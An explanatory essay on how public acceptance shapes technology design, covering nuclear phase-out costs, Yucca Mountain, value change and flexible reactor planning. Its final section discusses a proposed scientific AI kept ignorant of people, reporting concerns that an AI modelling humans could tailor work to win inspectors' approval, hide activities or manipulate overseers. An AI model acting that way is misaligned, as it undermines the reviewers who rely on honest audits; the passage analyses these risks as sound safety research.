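The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette argues in *Risk and Rationality* (1991) that when data are poor, protecting the public should take priority over protecting producers. An assessor may reject a safe technology, which mostly hurts its producers, or approve a dangerous one, which mostly hurts the public. Scientists usually want strong evidence before they accept that an effect exists, and an assessor who applies the same standard to harm will tend to favour producers. Shrader-Frechette gives the public priority partly because the people exposed to the danger have often not consented to it.

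Expert estimates are still useful. An analyst can publish both coal figures, or show how a conclusion changes with the burden of proof. But following the evidence leaves some choices open, and experts have no special authority over those.

In *Fear of Democracy*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006) describe *cultural cognition*, the tendency to adopt factual beliefs about a danger that express one's view of a good society. Someone who distrusts large corporations, for instance, may find it easier to believe that nuclear reactors are unsafe. They object that expert cost-benefit analysis cuts the law off from these views of society, but concede that this separation may also be the best defence of such analysis, because it keeps regulation from becoming a fight over whose way of life the state endorses.

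Sunstein answered that cultural cognition is largely a result of people's limited ability to reason about risk. Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural evaluations of risk*, replied that worldviews shape experts' judgements as well, and that a democracy cannot simply dismiss the public's. Both sides could be right about different parts of the same objection. Someone might oppose nuclear power partly because they want a society with fewer large corporations, which is a value, and partly because they believe a power reactor can explode like an atomic bomb, which is a mistake even if a value led them to it.

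Sunstein and Breyer were also writing about governments. A company that designs reactors or seeds has a weaker claim than a government to overrule the public, because it has a financial stake in the decision and because specialists tend to rate their own technology as safer than other people do.

### Taebi's attempt to combine acceptance and ethics

Taebi thinks neither public acceptance nor ethical analysis is enough by itself. A community may accept a project because it lacks information or needs the money, and people not yet born cannot accept or reject it. But philosophers who judge a technology without consulting the people affected can also go wrong. Those people have a moral right to be informed, they know local conditions, and their emotions may point to an ethical problem. Their consent cannot be an absolute requirement, though, because a veto for every individual would stop almost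 any large project.

Taebi's proposed solution is *wide reflective equilibrium*, a method from the philosopher John Rawls. Participants compare people's considered judgements about a particular case, general moral theories, and principles that lie between the two. They revise whichever seems least defensible until all three fit together or it becomes clear why they do not.

For a nuclear waste store shared by several countries, the relevant theories concern justice between generations and between nations, and the principles might include openness and avoiding undue burdens on later generations. A shared store could be better for later generations because planners could choose the best rock in several countries and there would be fewer sites to guard, but one country would have to take the others' waste. Taebi suggests asking everyone to judge the proposal as if the store would be in their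 own country. Their answers would probably be cautious, but any agreement would be fairer to the eventual host.

Taebi admits that the participants may never agree and that the method needs testing. People must be willing to reconsider their views, and someone fighting a project may not be willing. Any agreement also only covers the people consulted at the time, and a plant that opens twelve years later will face a partly different public.

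### What Germany's nuclear phase-out cost

Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors in 2011, after the Fukushima accident, and two more by the end of 2017. The government had made no cost-benefit assessment, according to the Toulouse School of Economics' *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany* (2020). Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha later estimated what the closures had cost in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2020).

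A machine-learning model trained on data from 2010 to 2017 on electricity demand, fuel prices, weather and power-plant output predicted each plant's hourly output, both with the reactor closures and as if the reactors had kept running. On data it had not seen, the model explained 93% of the variation in plants' annual output.

The closures removed an average of 53 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity a year. Hard coal supplied 28.5 terawatt-hours of the replacement, net imports 10.2 and gas 8.3. Jarvis and colleagues used each plant's emission rates and earlier studies of the harm from air pollution to calculate that the extra pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. They valued each death at $7.9 million.

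| Effect of the closures | Cost, $ billion a year |
|---|---|
| Deaths from air pollution | 8.7 |
| Climate damage, at $50 per tonne of CO₂ | 1.8 |
| More expensive generation and imports | 1.6 |
| Illness from air pollution | 0.2 |
| Lower accident risk and less waste | −0.2 |
| **Total (from unrounded figures)** | **12.2** |

The number of deaths is the most uncertain part. A second method, which used readings from pollution monitors and counted only people living within 20 kilometres of a plant, gave roughly 540 deaths a year, at a cost of $4.3 billion. Valuing a life at $3 million instead lowers the original total to $6.4 billion. Multiplying the external cost of nuclear power by ten raises the benefit of closure from $0.2 billion to about $2 billion. With all three changes, the closures would still cost around $3 billion a year.

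The published article, by Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), gives a lower range of €3–8 billion a year. According to *Out of phase* (Deschenes, 2022), the article uses data up to 2019, and the switch to coal and imports remains after allowing for faster investment in renewables.

The 2020 paper also calculates how likely an accident would have to be to justify the policy. Over 21 years, $12 billion a year comes to about $250 billion. The highest estimate for the cost of Fukushima is $750 billion, so the chance of a similar accident in Germany over that period would have to be about one in three. At the low end of the revised range, it would have to be about one in ten. The paper cites an estimate that the world has an even chance of such an accident every 60 to 150 years. Germany had under 4% of the world's reactors, which implies a chance of at most about 1% over 21 years if its reactors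 were as safe as average. On these figures, the closures are justified only if accident damage counts at least ten times as heavily as other damage.

Some people may do so after careful thought. Some members of a commission that advised the German government in 2011 held that a nuclear catastrophe could not be weighed against ordinary harms at all. Others were willing to compare risks, and supported a phase-out because they believed safer alternatives were available. The estimate directly challenges the second group's reasoning, since much of the replacement was coal.

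Critics question what the study compares. In Grist's *The cost of Germany going off nuclear power*, the researcher Mark Delucchi objects that everyone already knew coal was likely to do more harm than nuclear power, and that the important question is how much nuclear power the world should have in the long run. His objection matters for designers because keeping a finished reactor open is much cheaper than building one. *What if Germany had invested in nuclear power?* (Emblemsvåg, 2024) does consider new plants, but *Critical response to the scientific article* (Wietschel, Breitschopf and colleagues) disputes its analysis.

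The result also depends on how much wind and solar power Germany would have built if the reactors had stayed open. Renewables grew by more than enough to replace the lost nuclear output, so they could have replaced coal instead, but Germany might have built fewer of them. The University of Sussex's *Nuclear vs renewable energy and the critical importance of independent research* (2020) describes a cross-country comparison that linked more nuclear power with less renewable power, though other researchers have criticised the comparison's methods. Jarvis and colleagues tested a case in which the closures led to an extra 30 terawatt-hours of renewables a year, and the cost fell only to $10.4 billion. However, the estimate may be too low because it leaves out deaths in neighbouring countries.

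Estimates of total deaths vary several-fold. A 2025 preprint, *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, finds 5,800 avoidable deaths. WePlanet, which campaigns for nuclear power, estimates 24,000 by March 2026 in *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026). The original rate of 1,100 a year would give about 16,500 over 15 years, but that rate comes from a period when coal plants ran more than they do now.

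In a 2015 survey, 81% of Germans supported the phase-out. They may not have known about the deaths, which nobody can trace to a particular power station, so the survey cannot show that they thought the policy was worth the deaths.

### What overriding Nevada cost

Ignoring local opposition can also be expensive. In 1987 the US Congress dropped possible nuclear waste sites in Texas and Washington state and told the Department of Energy to study only Yucca Mountain in Nevada. *An Integrated Approach to Nuclear Risk Governance in Decommissioning* describes opposition from Indigenous groups and local residents, who raised concerns about environmental justice and fairness to later generations. Nevada's governor vetoed the site in 2002, and Congress overrode the veto.

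The department applied for a licence in 2008. By then Harry Reid, a Nevada senator who opposed the project, was Senate majority leader. The Obama administration tried to withdraw the application in 2010, and Congress ended the funding the following year, after the government had spent about $15 billion. The government had also promised that it would start collecting spent fuel from power companies in 1998. By 2023 it had paid them more than $10 billion in damages for failing to do so.

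In 2015 the US nuclear regulator's staff finished reviewing the proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain. They found that the design met the safety requirements, but that the Department of Energy had not secured the necessary land and water rights.

Not all of this money can be attributed to overriding Nevada. A site with willing neighbours would also have needed years of research, and Yucca Mountain raised technical doubts, including about how fast water moved through the rock. Nobody has modelled the alternative as Jarvis and colleagues did for Germany. The closest comparison is Östhammar in Sweden, which accepted a waste store but already had a nuclear plant.

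The two cases support different sides of the dispute. In Germany, the people at risk from a reactor accident were mostly the same people who breathed the coal smoke, so comparing deaths from nuclear power and coal is fairly informative. Nevada had no nuclear power plants, and Congress was asking it to take waste from states that did. Estimating that the danger is low does not address the complaint that this was unfair.

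### A limit, a goal or an agreement

A designer can treat public acceptance as a hard limit, as one goal among several, or as something to earn by consulting people. The choice matters most when opinion later reverses.

Obeying a hard limit on a new design may cost little, even if public opinion later changes. In the invented example of three designs, a builder who chose B while A was unacceptable overpaid by only 8.

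A hard limit costs much more if it means destroying something that already works. Most Germans told pollsters in April 2023 that closing the last reactors was a mistake, but the reactors stayed closed. Münch's *Graveyard silence or calm before the storm?* reports that their towers have since been demolished. The phase-out is still disputed. Brussels Signal's *Former German finance minister claims nuclear phase-out has not harmed the country* (2026) reports that the head of the International Energy Agency has called it a "historic mistake". Keeping the closed reactors in working order would have made the decision cheaper to reverse, although maintaining idle reactors also costs money.

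Treating acceptance as a goal lets the designer trade it against cost. Suppose the builder in the same example starts in year 10 and counts A's unpopularity as a penalty of 5. A then scores 105, lower than B's 108, so the builder would choose A. But regulators and voters do not have to accept that trade. A would be finished in year 22 and stand idle until year 25, and if opinion stayed hostile, it might never open. This approach suits features that people like or dislike but would not block a project over, such as a building's appearance. If tastes change before construction, the designer can change the weights and compare the options again.

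Consultation can change both the design and the terms on which people accept it. Residents may ask for retrievable waste, independent monitoring or a share of the income, which a designer would not learn from a poll alone. Taebi warns that compensation can become a bribe, and objects to proposals to study people's attitudes to market a technology to them. Consultation is therefore more credible when the people consulted can refuse, as Östhammar could.

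An agreement can also specify what happens if people change their minds. *Reversible Experiments* discusses van de Poel's proposal to treat nuclear energy as a social experiment, in which society keeps learning about the risks and what it finds acceptable. A single decision before construction would no longer be final. If support fell, residents could use an agreed review to demand changes or closure. A project they had refused could also be proposed again on new terms if support rose. Investors may be reluctant to pay for a plant when nearby residents can withdraw their consent, and a right to reconsider is of little use if nobody can alter or close the plant at a reasonable cost.

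## Designing for acceptance that will change

The cost of altering or closing a plant depends largely on choices its designers made years earlier. Researchers at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands have studied how designers can prepare for changes in what people value. Other engineers have tried to calculate what such preparation is worth.

### Five kinds of value change

*Value change* is a change over time in the values that matter for a technology, their relative importance, or what people think they require. *Design for value change* (van de Poel, 2018) proposed a classification of such changes, and *Tracing Long-term Value Change in (Energy) Technologies* (de Wildt, van de Poel and Chappin, 2021) described its five types with examples.

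| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| A new value emerges | Sustainability became a recognised value in the 1980s, as people tried to balance economic growth with environmental limits |
| An existing value becomes relevant to a technology | Boiler safety became a main concern in steamboat design only after several boilers had exploded |
| Values change priority | Car designers first concentrated on protecting occupants, then gave more weight to pedestrians |
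| A value changes meaning | Privacy once meant mainly being left alone, and now often means control over personal data |
| Designers specify a value differently | Refrigerator safety used to require a coolant that could not burn, and now requires a low risk of explosion |

The refrigerator example shows how a specification can change while the value behind it stays the same. Manufacturers chose CFCs as coolants partly because they do not burn. After scientists discovered the hole in the ozone layer and governments banned CFCs, engineers reconsidered flammable coolants. Modern refrigerators contain far less coolant than those of the 1930s, so a flammable coolant can still be safe.

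The types overlap. Van Der Weij, Steinert and colleagues point out in *Value Change and Technological Design* (2023) that the shift in car design also counts as a new specification of safety. The distinctions still help designers judge how much they may have to redo. When US regulators demanded stronger pipe supports in the 1970s, they specified safety differently, and builders could respond by replacing parts. In France, the demand that later generations be able to reverse waste disposal conflicted with the original aim of sealing the store and leaving it.

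Public acceptance can also change when people's values do not, as when a gas shortage raises support for nuclear power. De Wildt and colleagues distinguish the values people actually hold from those they have good reasons to hold, which parallels the difference between public and ethical acceptability.

Researchers disagree about how fast values change, as van de Poel (2022) describes in *Understanding value change*. Geert Hofstede, who studied national cultures, held that cultural values take 50 to 100 years to change unless there is an extreme event. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued that people form their values before adulthood and mostly keep them, so a society's values change as one generation replaces another. Other studies have found faster shifts after terrorist attacks, the financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic.

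US support for more nuclear plants rose by 16 percentage points between 2020 and 2025, much too quickly for generational replacement to explain. If Inglehart is right that values change mainly through generational replacement, most of that rise came from something else, such as a less favourable view of the alternatives.

Van de Poel argues that no general law governs value change and no single cause drives it. Researchers may find recurring mechanisms but cannot assume that a particular one will operate in a new case. Designers should therefore anticipate what they can and make technologies that people can adjust later.

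### Three design strategies

Van der Weij and colleagues recommend three strategies for coping with value change. *Adaptable design* lets people alter the product itself, as when users of an app change its settings to suit their values. *Flexibility in use* leaves the product as it is but allows people to use it in different ways. For example, people who become more concerned about energy can turn down a thermostat with a manual control but not a fully automatic one. A design has *value robustness* if it remains good enough, without being altered, when people rank or interpret values differently.

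An adaptable design only helps if the feature people come to object to is one that can be changed. The maker of an mRNA vaccine can change the sequence within days, but a new sequence won't satisfy people who distrust mRNA itself. Designers therefore need some idea of what people will object to before they decide which parts to make adjustable.

To design for value robustness, Van der Weij and colleagues suggest listing several sets of values that people might hold and choosing the design with the best average score across them. But that design could still score so low under one set of values that people would block it if they held those values.

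| | Current values | If safety matters more | If fairness matters more | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design P | 9 | 9 | 3 | 7 |
| Design Q | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

P has the better average, but people would block it if fairness became more important. Q stays acceptable under all three sets of values. Since public acceptability usually works as a minimum, a designer could discard every option that falls below it under at least one plausible set of values, then compare the averages of the rest.

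All three strategies can conflict with *technical robustness*, a product's ability to keep working when its parts, use or surroundings change. For example, a building is technically robust if it uses little energy in both today's climate and a warmer one. Van der Weij and colleagues warn that designers may achieve this robustness by removing ways to alter a product or use it differently.

Sealing a nuclear waste store makes it less dependent on future institutions but harder for later generations to reopen. A designer who expects values to change may have to accept a somewhat less robust store, as in France, or find a compromise, as in Sweden, where operators could still recover the canisters at great expense.

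### Scenarios, trials and texts

A *techno-ethical scenario* describes how a technology and people's moral views might change together. It starts with current moral views, then describes what new controversies the technology could cause and how people might settle them. A scenario about gene-edited food might begin with the common view that shoppers should know how their food was made. It could then describe a dispute over unlabelled products that ends when shoppers lose interest or governments require labels.

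De Wildt and Schweizer used a more systematic method, *cross-impact balances*, to study voice assistants and gene drives, which are genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population. Analysts judge how far each possible development would encourage or hinder the others, then look for consistent combinations. Scenarios like these can reveal an objection nobody had considered, but they do not show how likely it is.

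Small-scale trials can reveal reactions that people would not have predicted, even about themselves. During early trials of Google Glass, spectacles with a built-in camera, people felt that it invaded their privacy even when it was not recording. Protecting all the data it collected would not have met this objection, because people were uncomfortable simply sitting opposite someone who wore it. Van der Weij and colleagues suggest combining prototypes with questionnaires and group discussions to find such problems before a product is widespread and difficult to withdraw.

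Trials suit spectacles and food better than reactors, because even a prototype reactor can take a decade to build. A trial also records only people's reactions at the time. Van der Weij and colleagues therefore want designers to keep monitoring values and revising the product throughout its life. *Value Change Sensitive Design* (2025) proposes a way to do this. It uses diagrams to mark changes in a project, from its first design to its maintenance, and methods from historical research to trace the causes of those changes.

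Researchers can also track values by analysing large collections of texts. Searching for "privacy" misses articles that discuss the subject in other terms, and searching for "private" also finds articles about ownership. De Wildt and colleagues instead use a *topic model*, a program that finds groups of words that often occur together. They supply a few words for each value, such as "sustainable" and "renewable" for sustainability, and the program estimates which articles address that value.

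The method can find a value before it has a common name. In academic articles about energy policy, De Wildt and colleagues found discussion of sustainability from the 1970s, although the word came into use only in the late 1980s. They also found articles that addressed privacy without mentioning it, but their main example is doubtful. That article is about combining readings from household electricity meters, which can protect privacy, but according to its abstract the purpose is to plan the grid and predict demand.

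In another test, the team analysed 21,731 scientific articles on nuclear energy. Economic viability was the most common of five values until the late 1980s, when safety became more prominent. A reactor designer who relied on these articles would have learned about the change late, because US polls had recorded growing opposition in the 1970s. De Wildt and colleagues note that the number of articles may not measure a value's importance. More papers about safety could mean that engineers care more about it or that they have found more ways to improve it.

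Newspaper articles might follow public concerns more closely, though they also reflect what editors consider important. The results also depend on how the researchers understand each value, because they choose the search words. The method shows only correlations. In the nuclear data, attention to safety rose as reactor building slowed, but the rise may not have caused the slowdown.

### How well anticipation has been tested

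There is little direct evidence that any of these methods can predict changes in public acceptance. De Wildt and colleagues tested hypotheses about changes that had already happened. *Design for changing values*, a report in the EU's CORDIS research database covering the Delft project up to February 2023, describes computer tools for anticipating value change as still in development and mentions no test of their predictions.

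The closest large test of forecasting public acceptance covers social attitudes in general and gives little reason for confidence in such forecasts. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) describes how 86 teams of researchers received about three years of monthly US data in May 2020. The teams forecast up to 12 measures for the following year, including support for each main party, political polarisation and racial bias. The organisers compared these forecasts with those of 802 members of the public and with three simple statistical methods, such as assuming that each measure would return to its past average.

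On average, the researchers did no better than the public or the three simple statistical methods. They beat all three methods on only one of the 12 measures. In a second round six months later, with more recent data and 120 teams, they beat all three on five. Forecasts tended to be more accurate when teams had expertise in the subject, came from several disciplines, used simpler models and relied on past data.

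The first year of the pandemic was unusually hard to forecast, and none of the 12 measures concerned a technology. But the teams forecast only a year ahead, while a reactor designer may need to know what people will accept in ten or fifty years. The results suggest that designers should treat detailed long-term forecasts of opinion with caution, and at least compare them with the assumption that nothing will change.

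Polls taken early in a technology's development can also be a poor guide to later opinion. *Temporal stability of public acceptability of novel and established energy technologies* (2025) reports on 205 psychology students at the University of Groningen who rated four energy technologies twice, about four and a half months apart. The first ratings explained 59% of the variation in the second for nuclear power, but only 7% for carbon capture and storage, which most of the students knew little about.

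The percentage for wind power was only 22%, even though opinions of it were the most stable, because nearly everyone liked it, leaving little variation to explain. The average rating of carbon capture also barely changed, from 4.48 to 4.40 on a seven-point scale, because individual changes largely cancelled out. A poll might therefore have given a reasonable picture of the group's opinion in both periods. The risk is that people with weakly held opinions could later move in the same direction, for instance after an accident or a political campaign.

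Students who said they knew more about a technology did not give more stable ratings of it. Ratings were more stable when the technology was important to students and they did not have mixed feelings about it, but these two factors explained little of the variation in stability. Pollsters could still ask about both, because a designer can rely more on 60% support if the supporters have made up their minds.

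### Building reactors when acceptance is uncertain

Designers who cannot predict acceptance can try to build in *flexibility*, the ability to change a system later without being obliged to. Engineers also call this a real option. Cardin, Zhang and Nuttall (2017), in *Strategic Real Option and Flexibility Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, estimated what flexibility would be worth to a builder of reactors over 40 years.

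The model covers an invented province with six possible sites, in a developing country such as China or India. Its two uncertain inputs are electricity demand and public acceptance. Demand grows by about 10% a year on average, with some random variation. China's electricity production grew at that average rate between 2000 and 2014.

Acceptance depends on nuclear accidents, which the model rates on the International Nuclear Event Scale. The scale runs from 0, for an event with no safety significance, to 7, for a major accident. Three Mile Island was a 5, and Chernobyl and Fukushima were 7s. The model randomly assigns each year a level from 0 to 7, and each level is 3.5 times less likely than the one below it. It then adds up the levels for the past few years, on the assumption that memories of older accidents fade.

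| Total for recent years | Zone | What the builder can do |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | Safe | Run plants, expand them, build new ones and extend their lives |
| 5 or 6 | Warning | Run existing plants, but not expand, build or extend |
| 7 or more | Shutdown | Close every plant permanently and buy electricity elsewhere |

The builder follows *decision rules*, which set out in advance how to respond to events. If the plants have fallen short of demand by more than a chosen amount for three years in a row, and the total is in the safe zone, the builder adds reactors to existing plants. If none has room, the builder builds new plants on empty sites. Adding a reactor takes three years and building a new plant takes six. Another rule lets a plant that reaches the end of its 20-year life run for ten more years if the total is in the safe zone.

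Cardin and colleagues used decision rules because the standard formulas for pricing financial options do not fit construction well. Those formulas usually treat a rise followed by a fall the same as a fall followed by a rise. The order matters to a builder, because an early rise in demand may lead to a reactor that nobody needs once demand falls.

The team compared four plans, all of which had to close their reactors if the total reached the shutdown zone. A computer used ten simulated futures to search for the best starting reactors and the best numbers for each plan's rules. The team then tested the plans on 1,000 new futures.

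| Plan | What the builder can do later | Average cost, $ billion | Range, excluding the cheapest and dearest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Nothing, because all building happens at the start | 143 | 104–194 |
| Flexible A | Expand plants and build new ones | 120 | 79–175 |
| Flexible B | Extend plants' lives | 123 | 83–184 |
| Flexible C | All of these | 108 | 67–171 |

The most flexible plan cost $35 billion less than the fixed one on average, or about 24%. This is less than the combined $43 billion savings of plans A and B, because a builder who can add new reactors has less need to keep old ones running. The flexible plans' costs varied slightly more than the fixed plan's, but they were no worse in bad futures. Even at the expensive end of the range, plan C cost $23 billion less than the fixed plan.

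The fixed plan did better in a few futures. In one, the accident total reached 7 in year 22 and every plant closed. By then the fixed plan had produced more electricity because it started with more reactors, while the flexible plan's postponed capacity was never built.

### What the reactor model leaves out

The model's most important weakness is that only accidents affect acceptance. It cannot represent the rise in US support after 2020, or the low point in 2016 that Gallup connected with cheap petrol. It also cannot represent a dispute like Nevada's, in which people object to the unfairness of a project that regulators consider safe. Cardin and colleagues suggest that planners could use polls as well as accident scores, but their simulations do not include polls.

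The model also makes acceptance the same at all six sites, although in both Sweden and the United States some communities would accept nuclear waste and others would not. Shutdowns in the model are permanent, so a closed plant cannot reopen if public support returns, as Taiwan's Maanshan plant might.

Another problem is that the model adds up accident levels as ordinary numbers, even though each level represents an event about ten times more severe than the level below. One level 3 incident and two level 2 incidents within a few years would therefore close every plant, just as a single level 7 accident such as Fukushima would. With its chosen probabilities, the model also puts the chance of a level 7 accident over 40 years at only about 0.4%, whereas the world had two between 1986 and 2011.

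Much of the saving probably comes from responding to demand rather than to public opinion. At 10% annual growth, demand rises roughly fiftyfold in 40 years. Under the fixed plan, reactors are built only at the start and last 20 years, so none are left after year 26 and all electricity comes at a penalty price. Real reactors usually last much longer. Cardin and colleagues could have separated the two effects by running the model again with acceptance always in the safe zone.

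They did test other assumptions one at a time. Flexibility was worth less when demand grew more slowly, when the penalty for missing electricity was lower, and when a higher discount rate made future costs matter less. They also report that flexibility is worth less when the 3.5 in their formula is lower, and explain that accidents are then rarer. But a lower number makes severe accidents more common, so this result is hard to interpret. It may mean that flexibility loses value when acceptance is less secure, which would fit the example in which an early shutdown favoured the fixed plan.

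Most of the numbers are illustrative, including the limits of 5 and 7, and Cardin and colleagues say planners would need to adapt them to a real country. The model also leaves out the cost of closing plants and, more importantly, the extra cost of making them flexible. When flexibility is free, a well-chosen flexible plan should rarely do worse on average than a fixed one, because the builder can choose not to use the flexibility. The $35 billion is therefore the most this builder should pay for flexibility, not a net saving.

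### When flexibility is worth its price

A small invented example includes that extra cost. A fixed design costs 100, and its builder loses another 200 if public opinion turns against it. A flexible design costs 120, but its builder can adapt it for another 40. If p is the chance that opinion turns, the expected costs are:

```
fixed design:      100 + 200p
flexible design:   120 +  40p
```

At a 30% chance that opinion turns, the fixed design has an expected cost of 160 and the flexible one 132. The two are equal when the chance is 12.5%, which is the extra initial cost of 20 divided by the 160 that flexibility saves if opinion turns. The builder therefore only has to judge whether the chance is above or below 12.5%. This is much easier than making a precise forecast, although it may still be hard when the chance seems close to that figure.

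Flexibility is less attractive if opinion is likely to change late in the project's life. Suppose the change comes after 20 years and the builder discounts future costs by 5% a year. The later costs of 200 and 40 are then worth about 75 and 15 today, and the break-even chance rises to 33%. At a 30% chance, the fixed design is now slightly cheaper, at about 123 against 125.

The adaptation may also fail to win people over. Few Americans who had refused mRNA vaccines took Novavax's protein vaccine, for example. If people object to nuclear power as such, an option to replace one type of reactor with another may be worth nothing. If the adaptation has only an even chance of working, and the builder loses the full 200 in cases where it wouldn't, the break-even chance doubles to 25%.

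A value-robust design is sometimes the better choice. If a third design costs 108 and people will accept it whether or not opinion changes, it is always cheaper than the flexible design, and cheaper than the fixed one whenever the chance of a change exceeds 4%. It is hard to know, though, that people will go on accepting it, so flexibility is most useful when designers expect opinion to change but cannot tell which objection will matter.

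Manufacturers have little reason to build flexibility into products they replace often, such as seasonal flu vaccines, because they can change the next version. In long-lived projects, flexibility may reduce safety as well as cost money. The designers of a waste store, for example, should consider the risks of keeping it open before deciding that being able to change course is worth it.

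## What a scientific AI without knowledge of public attitudes would miss

Designers can prepare for an objection only if they have some idea of what people might object to. Some AI safety researchers have proposed making very capable AI safer by building a *human-model-free scientific AI*, which developers would train on science and engineering problems while keeping it from learning about people. If such a system designed technologies, it would know the physical limits on them but nothing about public acceptance.

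### The case for leaving people out

A *human model* is anything inside an AI system that represents what people prefer, approve of, believe or do. Some researchers build human models on purpose. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), for example, describes programs that learn from published psychology experiments to predict people's choices in laboratory tasks. Other systems acquire human models as a by-product of training on text written by people.

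In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant give reasons to avoid human models in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In their main example, developers want an AGI to design the mass transit system for a new city. They first test it on made-up city data. The designs look reasonable, and the system supports them with arguments and measurements. The developers must then decide whether to trust it with the real city.

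Kumar and Garrabrant think the strength of inspectors' approval as evidence depends partly on whether the system that produced the design has a human model. A system that knows what people tend to approve of may produce designs that suit the inspectors better than the passengers. The inspection is then no longer an independent audit, so approval is weaker evidence that the design is good. Kumar and Garrabrant compare such a system to a student who studies past tests instead of the subject.

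To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose half of a system's designs are good and inspectors approve all of those. If the system knows only about transit, inspectors also approve 10% of the bad designs, so about 91% of approved designs are good. If the system knows what impresses inspectors, they might approve 60% of the bad designs, and the figure drops to about 63%. However, knowledge of people could also improve the designs, since a transit system should go where people want to travel. If it raised the share of good designs from 50% to 90%, about 94% of approved designs would be good, even if inspectors still approved 60% of the bad ones.

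Some of the problem remains even when a system has no human models. Developers will change the system each time inspectors find a flaw, and after many rounds they may end up with a version whose flaws the inspectors cannot see. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure toward hidden flaws to be weaker than in a system that is itself working to win approval.

They also worry that a bug could make a system pursue the opposite of its intended goal, which would probably be worse if the goal concerned human welfare than if it concerned abstract puzzles. A system that understands people's psychology could also more easily hide its activities or manipulate the people in charge. More speculatively, a detailed enough simulation of a person might itself be able to suffer, or might start to pursue its own goals.

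A year later, Hubinger (2020) described a version called STEM AI in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They would also use transparency tools, which examine what a neural network is computing, to check that the model's computations were not about anything else. Hubinger suggested that such a system could still bring huge economic benefits and help cure major diseases.

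### Difficulties its supporters admit

The transit example also shows a weakness of the proposal. People will use the system, so the task is hard to describe without saying something about them. Kumar and Garrabrant add that even abstract puzzles carry some information about whoever wrote them.

Somebody also has to restate a useful task as a problem that does not mention people. Explicit goals usually leave out things people care about, which is one reason researchers want AI systems to learn what people mean. A system with no model of people cannot fill in what the brief omits, so if its developers forget to mention public acceptability, the system will ignore it in its designs.

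Leaving out human models would also rule out most of the practical safety methods that Kumar and Garrabrant list, because those methods rely on human feedback or judgement. For example, people who correct a system's reasoning step by step inevitably teach it something about themselves.

Hubinger doubts that ignorance of people would be enough to make a very powerful system safe. Such a system might still develop aims that conflict with human interests, or build a second system that considers the outside world. It also could not help make other AI systems behave as people want, because that work requires thinking about people. It could therefore speed up the development of powerful technology, including more dangerous AI, without making that AI any safer.

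### How close existing systems come

Today's strongest scientific AI systems do not fit the proposal for an AI without knowledge of public attitudes. They are general language models, trained to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of human writing. That writing covers Chernobyl, opinion polls, supermarket boycotts and vaccine refusal. When asked to design a nuclear waste store, such a model can address whether the waste should be retrievable, even if the user hasn't mentioned it.

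Narrow scientific models are the closest existing examples of an AI without knowledge of public attitudes. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shape a protein folds into, learned from protein sequences and structures and has no information about what people think of genetic engineering. But it answers only one kind of question, and scientists decide which proteins to study and what to do with the results. The proposed system would have as little information about people as AlphaFold does, but it could work across all of science and engineering.

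Recent research on filtering training data shows that developers can remove a topic. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tests whether leaving out documents related to biological threats keeps a model from learning about them. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medicine while keeping biology by filtering individual tokens (words or parts of words) instead of whole documents. Their largest model did little better than guessing on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in biology. An unfiltered model could have matched its performance on medical text with about 1/7,000 of the computing power.

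Knowledge of people would be much harder to filter out than medical knowledge, because it appears in almost everything people write. Current filters have other aims. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes filtering out sexual content and sensitive personal details. A model can still learn how people in general think after details such as addresses are removed.

Other researchers begin training with data other than human text. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses generated grids of cells that change according to simple local rules. Models that first learned to predict these grids later became up to 6% better at predicting ordinary text. *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (2026) uses artificial grammars, music and protein sequences in a similar way. Both projects then train the models on human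 language. Lee and colleagues hope eventually to do most of the training on artificial data, with a limited amount of human text to teach the model what words mean.

Ineffable Intelligence, a London company founded by the AI researcher David Silver, raised $1.1 billion to pursue superintelligence through reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward (Kahn, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, 2026). Two of its investors, Huang and Lin, say in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the system will not learn by imitating people. They hope it will discover all knowledge for itself, presumably including knowledge of people, so it may not stay ignorant of them even though it starts without human data.

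None of these projects tries to build a broadly capable scientific AI that knows nothing about people, so we have to reason about the consequences for technology design, using the three histories as a guide.

### A thought experiment with three briefs

Imagine that developers have succeeded. Their system understands physics, chemistry, biology and engineering, including how radiation damages cells and how vaccines cause fevers. It has no information about what people like, fear or believe. They give it three briefs in purely physical and biological terms:

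- Design a reactor and waste store that supply electricity at the lowest cost over 60 years. Keep expected deaths below a set limit and isolate the waste for 100,000 years.
- Design a maize plant with the highest possible yield that is safe to eat and needs little water or pesticide.
- Design a vaccine that protects as many people as possible within a year of a new virus appearing, with serious side effects below a set rate.

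Under each of the three briefs, the system would rate as equally good some options that people would treat very differently. The briefs still seem complete, and a competent engineer might have written them.

| Brief | A difference it would not count | A subproblem it would have no reason to pose |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor and waste store | One accident that kills 1,000 people every 1,000 years, or one death a year | How to let later generations reverse the decision to bury the waste |
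| Maize | A useful gene from a bacterium, or an equally good one from a wild relative | How to remove a harmless marker gene |
| Vaccine | A method that people trust, or an equally effective one that they fear | How to protect people who refuse the best vaccine |

In the first brief, both patterns of accidents cause one expected death a year, so the system would choose the cheaper design. Sjöberg's finding that people respond mainly to the severity of an accident suggests that the public would not be indifferent between the two. The system would also have no reason to prefer PIUS, the Swedish reactor designed so that a layman could understand its safety, to a conventional reactor with the same risk and cost. It would choose the site for the waste store based on its rock, without considering whether the residents had agreed.

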